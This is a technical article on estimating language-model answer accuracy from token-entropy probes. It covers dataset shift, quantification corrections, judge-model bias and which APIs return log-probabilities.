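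An operator should therefore choose or reject a probe by comparing its accuracy estimates with the known accuracy of whole held-out slices, rather than by its AUROC.

### Two kinds of shift

Suppose an operator trains a probe on 1,000 responses, half of them correct, and the profile records only whether entropy is low or high. Entropy is low in 80 per cent of the correct responses and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. So 400 correct and 150 wrong responses have low entropy, and 100 correct and 350 wrong ones have high entropy. A calibrated probe predicts that a response is correct with probability 400/550, or 0.73, if its entropy is low and 100/450, or 0.22, if its entropy is high.

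In a new slice, 40 per cent of the responses have low entropy. The slice estimate is $0.40 \times 0.73 + 0.60 \times 0.22$, or about 42 per cent. The estimate is correct if low-entropy responses in the slice are still right 73 per cent of the time and high-entropy ones 22 per cent. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of profiles changes but the chance of being correct given the profile stays the same.

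Under label shift, accuracy changes, but the profiles of correct responses and of wrong responses each stay the same. Low entropy still occurs in 80 per cent of correct responses and 30 per cent of wrong ones. In a slice with 20 per cent accuracy, the share of responses with low entropy is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3$, which is also 40 per cent. The estimate is therefore 42 per cent again, which is 22 percentage points too high.

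The estimate is too high because the probe learned its probabilities where half the responses were correct. In the 20 per cent slice, a low-entropy response is right only 40 per cent of the time, since 16 of every 100 responses are correct with low entropy and 24 are wrong with low entropy. The table shows the same calculation for three slices under label shift:

| True accuracy | Share with low entropy | Slice estimate | Error in points |
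|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | 60% | −30 |

The estimates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true accuracies, so they rank the slices correctly. But their values are badly wrong, because they change by only 2.5 points for every 10 points of true accuracy. A slice with no correct responses would get an estimate of 37 per cent, and a flawless one 63 per cent, so an alarm set to go off below 30 per cent would never do so.

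The compression depends on how well the probe separates correct responses from wrong ones. Its average prediction is 0.63 for correct responses and 0.37 for wrong ones, a difference of about 0.25, so the estimate moves by about 0.25 points for each point of change in the true accuracy. A perfect probe would have a difference of 1 and no compression. Separating individual responses therefore matters under label shift, though it is unnecessary under covariate shift.

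Under label shift, the error is zero when the slice has the same accuracy as the training data, and it grows as the slice's accuracy moves above or below that level. This may be one reason Memoli Buffa and Del Corro got their best estimates from training sets on which the models were right about 40 to 65 per cent of the time. They attribute the result to training the probe on both successes and failures. Label shift would produce the same pattern, because a training accuracy near the middle of the range is never very far from a slice's accuracy.

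### Which shift occurs in practice

Moreo associates covariate shift with problems in which the features cause the class, and label shift with problems in which the class causes the features. A pandemic can produce label shift: more patients have pneumonia, but the X-rays of those who have it may look much as before. Entropy and correctness fit neither description, because both depend on the question and on what the model has learned. Entropy doesn't cause errors, and most of it isn't caused by them. There is therefore no strong reason to expect either shift in its pure form.

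Published figures provide a rough test of pure label shift. Under pure label shift, a score's AUROC would be the same on every benchmark, because AUROC depends only on how the score is distributed among correct responses and among wrong ones. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's data, the AUROC of mean entropy for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.56 on MATH, 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.53 on OlympiadBench, so these benchmarks evidently differ in more than accuracy. One plausible reason is that hard questions require longer, less certain reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

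Other results look much more like label shift. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tests a trained confidence score, accepting answers that score above 0.5. On familiar kinds of question, the language model was right 81 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the accepted answers were right. On unfamiliar kinds, these figures fell to 65 and 88 per cent. The score still ranked answers better than the token logprob did, with an AUROC 0.09 higher, compared with 0.08 higher on familiar questions. Under pure label shift, the odds that an accepted answer is right should fall in the same proportion as the odds for all answers, from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. The observed 88 per cent is very close, although a single pair of figures can't exclude other explanations.

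*Shared Doubt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for confidence probes trained in one language and applied in another. Calibration carried over best between languages in which the model had similar accuracy, and the paper suggests this is because the label shift was smaller.

A slice can also break both conditions at once. In a slice of questions that invite popular misconceptions, low-entropy answers are less likely to be right than in the training data, and wrong answers have lower entropy. González, Moreo and Sebastiani call this concept shift in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023). Neither averaging the predictions nor correcting for label shift accounts for this shift.

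Even under covariate shift, averaging works only for profiles that were present in the training data. This condition is harder to meet with larger profiles, because a new response is more likely to have an unfamiliar combination of 17 statistics than of two. But a larger profile can show differences between slices that a single number would not show.

### Correcting for a change in accuracy

Quantification is the field concerned with estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data. Researchers use it to track, for example, the share of positive opinions about a politician. The simplest method, classify and count, assigns each item to a class and calculates each class's share. Probabilistic classify and count averages the predicted probabilities instead. The slice estimate uses this second method, with "correct response" as the class.

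Classify and count can be wrong even without any shift. In the worked example, counting every low-entropy response as correct gives an estimate of 55 per cent on the training data, where the accuracy is 50 per cent. Averaging the probe's probabilities avoids this error because they already account for how often its classifications are wrong.

Adjusted classify and count corrects for label shift. If $a$ is the slice's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct responses with low entropy and $f$ the share of wrong ones with low entropy, the observed share $c$ of low-entropy responses must be

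$$c = t\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{c - f}{t - f}$$

For the slice where 40 per cent of responses have low entropy, this gives $(0.40-0.30)/(0.80-0.30) = 0.20$, which is the true accuracy under label shift. For the slice where 75 per cent do, it gives 0.90. The same correction works for average predictions if $t$ and $f$ are replaced by the average prediction for correct responses and the average for wrong ones.

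The correction is valid only if the two shares are the same in the slice as in the training data. If covariate shift produced the 40 per cent, the uncorrected estimate of 42 per cent was right and the correction changes it to 20 per cent. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that practitioners have used the correction since at least the 1960s, but that most favourable reports come from controlled tests that imposed label shift, so they are weak evidence about naturally occurring shifts.

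The correction also magnifies sampling error. In a sample of 100 responses, a low-entropy share of 40 per cent has a standard error of about five points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles this to ten. If low entropy occurred in 45 per cent of correct responses and 35 per cent of wrong ones, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 50 points. The correction can also give an impossible result. In the original example, a low-entropy share of 25 per cent gives an accuracy of minus 10 per cent. If the sample is large, a value that far outside the possible range is good evidence that the assumption is wrong.

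*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests a more general check. Under label shift, every classifier should give the same corrected value, so clear disagreement is evidence against label shift. Suppose that 70 per cent of correct training responses and 40 per cent of wrong ones are short. If the new slice has 20 per cent accuracy and label shift holds, 46 per cent of its responses will be short, and the correction gives 0.20 again. If 55 per cent are short, the correction gives 0.50, and the operator should trust neither figure. Agreement is weaker evidence for label shift, especially between signals as closely related as entropy and length.

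Another method, SLD, takes the slice estimate as a first guess at the accuracy, rescales the odds of every prediction to match that guess, averages the new probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats. In the worked example, the estimate falls from 42 per cent to 37, then 33, and eventually settles at 20. According to González and colleagues, SLD won a recent competition for quantification methods. It is smoother than a single correction, but it assumes label shift just as much.

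González and colleagues tested six quantification methods, including all of those above, on several kinds of simulated shift. None was robust to every kind, and some that worked well under label shift failed under other kinds. Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier on unlabelled data, estimating the share of a class and estimating a classifier's accuracy are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. Calibrating a probe on an unlabelled slice is therefore no easier than estimating the slice's accuracy directly.

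### Average thresholded confidence

ATC replaces the probe's probabilities with binary predictions, counting a response as correct if its score exceeds a threshold learned from labelled data. For a language model, the score can be negative accumulated entropy.

Suppose ten labelled responses have accumulated entropies of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70, 90 and 120 nats, and seven of the ten are correct. The ATC cut-off must leave seven responses on the confident, lower-entropy side, so it could be 60 nats. If a new slice has five responses with entropies of 12, 35, 55, 80 and 150 nats, three of them are below 60, and ATC estimates the slice's accuracy as 60 per cent.

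The seven responses below 60 nats don't have to be the seven correct ones. If two of them are wrong, two of the three above the cut-off must be right, and the mistakes balance. The error of ATC on any slice is

$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = \Pr(\text{confident and wrong}) - \Pr(\text{unconfident and right})$$

The threshold makes the average prediction equal accuracy on the labelled sample. On a new slice, the estimate is right only if wrong answers predicted to be correct are still as common as correct answers predicted to be wrong.

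Memoli Buffa and Del Corro treat ATC as a special case of averaging in which every prediction is 0 or 1. Suppose that half the training responses are correct, and that 75 per cent of the correct ones and 25 per cent of the wrong ones pass the threshold. A calibrated probe using the same split would predict 0.75 for responses that pass and 0.25 for those that don't. In a slice where 35 per cent of responses pass, ATC estimates an accuracy of 35 per cent and the probe estimates 42.5 per cent. Under covariate shift, the probe's estimate is exactly right. Under label shift, the true accuracy is 20 per cent, so both estimates are too high, but ATC's is closer. This may partly explain why, when Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimated accuracy on science and mathematics benchmarks, the best versions of ATC had lower errors than the probe they used by default. However, ATC needs right-or-wrong labels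 and can't use a judge's graded scores.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC's estimate depends only on how a score ranks the responses. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm moves the threshold along with the scores, so the same responses pass. Recalibration that leaves the order unchanged therefore has no effect on ATC's estimate.

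Perplexity, the average negative log-likelihood and the geometric mean of the token probabilities rank responses by confidence in the same order, so all three should give the same ATC estimate. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results, perplexity and the average negative log-likelihood had identical errors, but the geometric mean had a different one. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The code may have treated a high geometric mean as a sign of low confidence.

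Maaz and colleagues also compared ways of scoring a single distribution. The top probability and the negative entropy always rank distributions over two classes in the same order, but they can rank distributions over three classes differently. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same top probability but entropies of 1.03 and 0.69 nats. In their tests on classifying tweets and banking queries, the choice of score made little difference, and they recommend the top probability.

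Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is right under one kind of shift. They analysed a simple classifier that uses a reliable feature and a misleading one that matches the true class in most but not all of the training data. When the misleading feature matches the class less often, accuracy falls and ATC estimates it exactly. But if the reliable feature also varies over a narrower range, ATC overestimates accuracy.

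Their experiments on images showed a similar limit. On the LIVING-17 dataset, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of about 4 percentage points when the new images showed the same subgroups as the training data, and about 11 points when the subgroups were new. ATC still did better than the alternatives they tried. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models, then applies an ATC-style threshold to compensate for the remaining errors.

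### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that every method of estimating accuracy, like ATC, fails in some cases unless the assumptions about the shift are strong enough. Even with unlimited labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled data from the new slice, an operator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if those assumptions leave a single possible relation between features and labels in the slice.

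In the worked example, the slice with 40 per cent low-entropy responses has an accuracy of 42 per cent under covariate shift and 20 per cent under label shift. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so a method that uses only those data gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove the same point for two overlapping bell curves. Collecting more unlabelled responses makes the operator more certain that the low-entropy share is 40 per cent, but it doesn't show which shift occurred.

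The result means that the accuracy of these estimates always depends on an assumption about the shift, even if no one has stated it. It doesn't mean that the estimates are usually bad. A weaker assumption can still give a useful bound. An operator who has reason to believe that the chance of being correct at every profile is within ten points of what the probe learned can conclude that the bias of the slice estimate is at most ten points.

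Labeling a few responses from the slice itself can also distinguish the two cases. Of 25 low-entropy responses, about 18 would be correct under covariate shift and 10 under label shift.

### Adapting confidence with unlabelled data

Several methods from 2026 nevertheless use unlabelled prompts from a new population to adjust confidence scores. They are consistent with the impossibility result because each one also uses additional information and makes an assumption about it.

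Dey and colleagues start with a basic confidence score and a probe that has access to richer inputs. They train the probe on labelled data from a familiar population, then run it on unlabelled prompts from a new population. They then fit an isotonic curve that maps the basic score to the probe's predictions, which they treat as labels. In deployment, the system needs only the score and the curve.

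They prove that a probe's errors matter only if they remain after averaging over all responses with the same score. In a simulation, they compared three probes with the same overall squared error. Two had errors that cancelled out at each score, and with 2,000 prompts their curves were almost as good as possible, with an excess squared error of at most 0.00003. The third always predicted 0.08 too high, which gave its curve an excess squared error of 0.0064 (0.08 squared) that more prompts didn't reduce. For a slice estimate, errors only have to cancel over the whole slice, which is a weaker requirement, but a constant offset still biases the estimate.

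Dey and colleagues also derive their own version of the impossibility result. Two populations can look identical in scores and probe predictions even though accuracy is sixteen points higher on one than on the other. Any curve will give both the same estimate, so it will be at least eight points off for one of them.

The method was tested on real data with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B under changes of difficulty, task and subject. With 500 labelled prompts from the old population and 500 unlabelled ones from the new, it had 4.9 to 16.4 per cent lower squared error than isotonic calibration on the old labels alone. The probe did even better when used directly instead of through the curve. An operator with an entropy profile for every response should therefore give it directly to the probe.

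Adapting a learned score to harder MATH problems reduced the overall error for the Llama model but increased the error on prealgebra questions. It did not clearly improve results for the Qwen model. The prealgebra result matters for monitoring because an adjustment that helps on average can make a particular slice worse.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between answers in place of labels. For each unlabelled prompt, they sample two responses and record whether the final answers match. A single comparison is a very noisy measure of how consistently the model answers that prompt, but over many prompts with similar confidence scores, the share of matches converges to the average consistency. They then fit an isotonic curve that maps confidence scores to agreement. After that, the system needs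 only one response per prompt.

They tested this on 36 combinations of model and dataset, using 400 unlabelled prompts for each. The method reduced the expected calibration error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, while a comparison method trained on correctness labels reached 0.051. These figures are relevant to slice estimates because the bias on a set of responses can't exceed the expected calibration error on the same set. Gaps between predicted and actual accuracy that run in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the calibration error.

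The improvement was less reliable when the calibration prompts came from a different dataset. When token probabilities were recalibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, their error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. A new score they trained on the model's hidden states had an error of 0.095.

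An operator can avoid this problem by sampling the pairs from the slice itself, which requires generating a second response to a few hundred prompts. The remaining assumption is that consistency matches correctness, and Zollo and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers only consistency. When they measured consistency directly with 100 samples per prompt, its calibration error was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on question answering.

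## Results on open-ended conversations scored by a judge model

Open-ended requests, such as those for a bedtime story or advice about a difficult colleague, have no reference answer, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro train the probe to predict a judge model's scores. An estimate can match those scores perfectly and still misstate the quality of the responses if the judge is wrong. Open-ended requests also vary far more than mathematics problems do, so a slice's entropy may depend more on what users asked for than on how well the model answered.

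### The WildBench experiment

The prompts come from *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult requests from real users that its creators reviewed by hand. Many of the requests combine several constraints or call for both creativity and technical knowledge. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro kept at most two turns of each conversation, which gave them about 1,300 turns in 11 task categories, or roughly 118 per category.

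The same nine models that answered the MATH problems wrote responses of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, an OpenAI model, scored the responses, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The probe was a random forest regressor with 200 trees, each at most eight splits deep. Unlike in the random forest classifier, each tree returns the average score of similar training responses instead of the share that were correct. The researchers weighted the responses so that small categories counted as much as large ones.

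They trained a probe on 10 of the 11 categories and used it to predict the average score of the remaining one, repeating this for each category. Each model therefore has 11 predictions to compare with the judge's 11 averages.

### Why the predictions are centred

A separate probe predicts each category's score after training on the other ten, and this difference in training data alone distorts the comparison between the predictions and the judge's scores. Suppose the judge's scores average 0.70 over all 11 categories, with 0.80 for the best category and 0.60 for the worst. A probe that had learned nothing useful would predict the average of the ten scores it was trained on, which is 0.69 when the best category is held out and 0.71 when the worst is. Over all 11 categories, these predictions would have a correlation of −1 with the judge's scores.

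Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show how large this effect can be. They trained logistic regressions on random data and tested each one on the single example left out of its training set. The AUROC averaged 0.23, whereas a fair test would have averaged 0.5.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro remove the distortion by subtracting the mean of the training categories from each prediction. The useless probe's adjusted prediction is then zero for every category, and the spurious negative correlation disappears.

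This correction overcorrects if a probe's predictions don't follow the training mean. If a probe always predicted 0.70, the correction would add 0.01 for the best category and subtract 0.01 for the worst, so the corrected predictions would correlate perfectly with the category scores even though the probe had no information about them. A random forest's predictions are averages of training scores, so they should mostly follow the mean. The possible distortion is only a tenth of a category's distance from the overall average, so it matters only if the predictions hardly differ between categories.

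Centring makes the result a relative score. A value of +0.05 means that the category's predicted score is 0.05 above the average of the other ten. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also report no MAE for this experiment. The results therefore concern the ranking of categories and don't show whether a probe could accurately estimate a category's average score, such as seven out of ten.

### Agreement with the judge

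The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual category scores and the AUROC for picking out the four categories the judge scored lowest. The last column gives the correlation when the probe's only input was response length.

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | AUROC, worst four | Correlation, length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
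| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-3 3B | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

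Four models have high correlations, with intervals well above zero. The intervals of the other five include zero, and the estimate for Ministral-3 3B is negative. A model whose entropy separated right from wrong answers well on MATH didn't necessarily do well here. Accumulated entropy had its highest AUROC on MATH for Qwen3 4B, at 0.93, but that model's correlation on conversations was only 0.22.

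Each correlation comes from only 11 points, so the intervals are wide and the division between the four models with strong correlations and the other five is less certain than it looks. The gap between GPT-OSS 20B (0.54) and Gemma-3 4B (0.79) could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Phi-3.5-mini and Ministral-3 3B is too large for that. The four strong results also aren't independent, because every model answered the same prompts and the same judge scored the answers.

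A probe correctly identifies the four worst categories if it scores each of them below each of the other seven, which makes 28 comparisons. The Llama-3.1 8B probe got all 28 right, the Phi-3.5-mini probe 27, and the two Gemma probes 23 each. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared these results with all 330 ways of choosing four categories from eleven. A random ranking would do at least as well as the Llama or Phi probe less than one per cent of the time, and at least as well as the Gemma probes 5.5 per cent of the time.

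Ministral-3 8B also got 23 comparisons right, despite its correlation of 0.38. The researchers suggest that its entropies may still help an operator decide which categories to examine first. The evidence for this is weak, because if the five weaker models were independent and their probes useless, at least one would do this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

### The length test

Judge models often give longer responses higher scores, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that the judging prompt they used is known to have this bias. A probe could therefore predict the judge's scores just by tracking length. To test this, they trained the same kind of random forest on length alone. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.91 for the entropy profile. Length was also a much weaker predictor than entropy for both Gemma models.

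Llama-3.1 8B is the exception, with 0.75 for length and 0.89 for entropy. The judge's preference for long responses probably isn't the reason here. Mean entropy was higher in the categories that the judge scored higher, but accumulated entropy (mean entropy times length) was almost unrelated to the score. The higher-scoring categories must therefore have tended to have shorter responses, whereas a preference for length would have favored longer ones.

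The researchers also added length to the entropy profile, which changed the correlation by no more than 0.01 for the four strong models. This test is weak evidence because the profile already contains accumulated and mean entropy, which together determine length. The comparison with length alone is better evidence, and it makes length an unlikely explanation for the results for Phi-3.5-mini and the Gemma models.

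### A reversed sign

On mathematics questions, incorrect responses tended to have higher entropy than correct ones. Across the WildBench categories, the relation has the opposite sign in all four strong models. The table gives the correlation of single statistics with the judge's category scores:

| Model | Mean | 90th percentile | Skewness | Accumulated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.93 | 0.81 |
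| Gemma-3 4B | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.89 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.88 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.84 | 0.03 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 0.60 | 0.63 | −0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.17 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.43 | −0.48 | 0.43 | −0.18 |

These correlations don't depend on training folds or centring, so the strong results in the previous table can't be an artefact of either. The most useful statistics differ from those on mathematics problems, where accumulated entropy was the best single statistic for most models. Here it is nearly useless for Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1 8B, while mean entropy works well for both.

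A reversed sign could be a presentation error, for example if someone had correlated entropy with how bad each category was. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro describe the values as correlations with the category scores themselves, which supports reading them as showing that higher entropy goes with higher scores. But other statistics in their table conflict with their definitions. The minimum token probability should fall as the maximum negative log-likelihood rises, so their correlations should have opposite signs, but for Phi-3.5-mini they are 0.77 and 0.78. The geometric mean of the token probabilities and the average negative log-likelihood have the same problem.

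The researchers most likely reversed the two probability statistics so that higher values mean more uncertainty. Reversing the judge's scores instead would flip every sign in the table, so the conflict would remain. The sign reversal is therefore probably real, but a published list of each category's mean entropy and judge score would show whether it is.

### Recognising the task instead of the quality

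If the sign is right, the judge gave higher scores to categories in which these models were less certain of the next word. This may be because creative tasks have both higher entropy and higher scores than technical ones, which seems more likely than uncertainty itself improving the responses.

There is good evidence for the first half of this explanation. *WaterMod* (2025), a paper on watermarking generated text, reports lower mean entropy for school mathematics and programming tasks than for continuing ordinary web text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), a small model predicted poems much worse than web pages or Wikipedia articles. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the sampling temperature that fits an existing text, and finds about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code. The last two studies measured existing text, while a monitor measures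 a model's own output, but their results agree with those of *WaterMod*.

The second half is plausible for models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, which can write a passable story more easily than working code. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't list each model's category scores, so it remains a guess.

An invented example with two categories shows how the sign could reverse:

| Category | Good responses | Entropy, good | Entropy, bad | Mean entropy |
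|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 80% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Code | 40% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Bad responses have higher entropy within each category, but across the two categories, higher entropy goes with better responses. Suppose the share of good code responses falls by 20 points to 20 per cent, raising mean entropy for code from 0.31 to 0.33 nats. A probe that had learned only the line through the two categories would raise its estimate of that share by about two points instead of lowering it.

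The actual probe may not fail this badly, because a random forest trained on individual responses can learn to separate code from stories and apply a different rule to each. But leaving a whole category out of training doesn't rule out the task-type explanation, because similar categories may remain in the training set. A probe trained without stories can still learn from role-play or brainstorming that similar text gets high scores.

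The same explanation could account for some of the differences between models. If GPT-OSS 20B is better at technical tasks than at creative ones, its best categories would have low entropy, and the correlation would be negative, as it is in the table. The variation between models would then reflect which tasks each model does well, and would be weak evidence of how well its entropy tracks quality. The 11 category scores for each model would be enough to check this.

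Repetition is another possible cause. A small model stuck in a loop can repeat the same lines thousands of times, with almost no entropy, until it reaches the token limit. The judge would score such a response very low. If some categories trigger loops more often than others, mean entropy would be lower in the badly scored categories. Low entropy would then indicate poor quality, but only through one kind of failure, which an operator could detect more easily by searching for repeated text. Repeating the analysis without responses that reached the token limit would show how much of the correlation comes from loops.

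### A test within categories

Comparing responses within a category would separate quality from task type. The researchers could train a probe on ten categories and correlate its predictions with the judge's scores for individual responses in the eleventh. If the probe only detects the type of task, the correlation should be near zero, or negative if the relationship it learned across categories reverses within them.

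The data for this test already exist. With 118 responses, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.18. Pooling all 1,300 turns, after subtracting each category's average prediction and average score, would reduce the margin to about ±0.05.

Even a positive result could partly reflect smaller differences in task type, such as between a poem and a short story. Sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing them only with each other would remove these differences too. The method would still be useful if it failed this stricter test, because operators also benefit from knowing that a slice contains harder requests than before.

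A useful baseline would ignore the responses and predict each prompt's score as the average score for similar requests. If this baseline ranked the held-out categories as well as the entropy probe does, the response entropies would add nothing to the ranking.

The most relevant test for monitoring would divide one category into smaller slices, such as programming languages within code, and check whether the probe ranks those slices correctly. An operator already knows that stories differ from code, and usually wants to know whether answers about one product or programming language are worse than the rest.

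### How judge error enters the estimate

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro point out that a probe trained on a judge's scores inherits the judge's biases. Their test can't detect such biases because the same judge supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, and they haven't compared the predictions with human ratings or a different judge's scores.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Let $s_1$ be the share of good responses that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), $s_0$ the share of bad responses that it rejects (its specificity) and $\theta$ the true share of good responses. The expected share that the judge accepts is

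$$J = (s_1 + s_0 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - s_0)$$

A judge that accepts 90 per cent of good responses and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones would accept 54 per cent of responses on a slice where 40 per cent are good, and 84 per cent on a slice where 90 per cent are good. It would overestimate the share of good responses when the true share is below 75 per cent and underestimate it when the true share is higher, so a true difference of 50 points between slices would shrink to 30. A probe that predicted this judge perfectly would make the same errors.

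If the two rates are known, adjusted classify and count can correct the figure, using the judge's verdict instead of high or low entropy. The operator subtracts $1 - s_0$ from the acceptance rate and divides by $s_1 + s_0 - 1$. An acceptance rate of 54 per cent then gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40 per cent, which is the correct figure. To estimate the two rates, people have to check some of the responses the judge scored.

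Lee and colleagues also derive confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in these rates. Suppose the rates above come from 100 good and 100 bad responses labelled by people, and the judge accepts 66 per cent of a very large slice. The corrected estimate is 60 per cent, with a margin of about eight points. Checking 200 random responses from the slice by hand would give a margin of about seven points, so this judge adds nothing for a single slice. But the same 200 labels can correct the judge's figures for many slices, as long as its error rates are the same in all of them. Lee and colleagues also show how to narrow the interval by starting with about ten labels of each kind and then collecting more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

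The correction also magnifies any error in the probe. If the probe overestimates the judge's acceptance rate by five points, dividing by 0.60 increases the error to more than eight points. The increase is larger with a less accurate judge. If the judge classified 68 per cent of good responses and 68 per cent of bad ones correctly, in line with the agreement rate in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, the divisor would be 0.36 and the same five-point error would become 14 points.

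According to Lee and colleagues, their estimate remains unbiased when the slice differs from the responses that people labelled, while existing alternatives can become biased. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful across task types. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of good responses in both code and stories, but rejects 70 per cent of bad code and only 40 per cent of bad stories, because faults in a story are less obvious. If 60 per cent of the responses in each category are good, it accepts 66 per cent of the code and 78 per cent of the stories. Correcting both figures with the error rates for code gives 60 per cent for code and 80 per cent for stories, so the correction increases the false difference from 12 points to 20.

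This leniency could contribute to the WildBench correlations. If the judge overrates creative writing, which has high entropy, a probe can closely match the judge's scores by learning to overrate it too. Human ratings of a sample from each category would show whether this is happening.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's judge gives scores from 1 to 10, so the yes-or-no formula doesn't apply directly, though Lee and colleagues discuss an extension to rating scales. Another option is prediction-powered inference, which adjusts an average by the average difference between predictions and human ratings. If a probe's average for a slice is 0.72 and people rate a random sample of the same responses 0.08 lower on average than the probe, the corrected estimate is 0.64. This removes both the probe's bias and the judge's, even if they are specific to that slice. The ratings have to come from the slice itself,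 because Lee and colleagues found that this method can be biased when the labelled responses come from a different population.

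## Getting the signal from deployed models

The method requires a server that returns top-k logprobs for each response it generates. Software for running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, does this on request. In late 2026, most of the strongest commercial models did not provide logprobs. Even where they are available, a change in how the model is served can shift them without changing the quality of its answers.

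### Which services return log-probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, by sending each the single letter "x". An endpoint is one model at one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23 per cent) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight and the other providers 20. The 23 per cent is not a share of traffic, because every endpoint counts equally however much it is used.

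The 164 models included every xAI model available and several of OpenAI's, but the count is now out of date for commercial models. The table is current as of the second half of 2026. Its OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Create chat completion*, the xAI row from xAI's *Inference API*, and the Anthropic row from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The Google row comes from a reply to J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

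| Provider | Models | Top-k logprobs | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | Up to 20 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | None | August 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | None | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | December 2026 |

OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that setting, so an operator who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses access to logprobs. In October 2026, OpenAI still listed the older GPT-4.1, which also returns logprobs, with no shutdown date.

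In an example from the documentation, GPT-6 Sol answers the prompt "Hello!" with a nine-token greeting, and the server returns two logprobs for each token. The truncated entropies add up to 0.99 nats, of which 0.58 comes from the choice between "Hello" and "Hi".

Documented logprob support doesn't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested four GPT-5 series models with reasoning off. All four returned the logprob of the sampled token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user requested two or more candidates per token. One logprob per token is enough to compute an average negative log-likelihood but not an entropy. Another user later got 20 candidates per token from GPT-5.4, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

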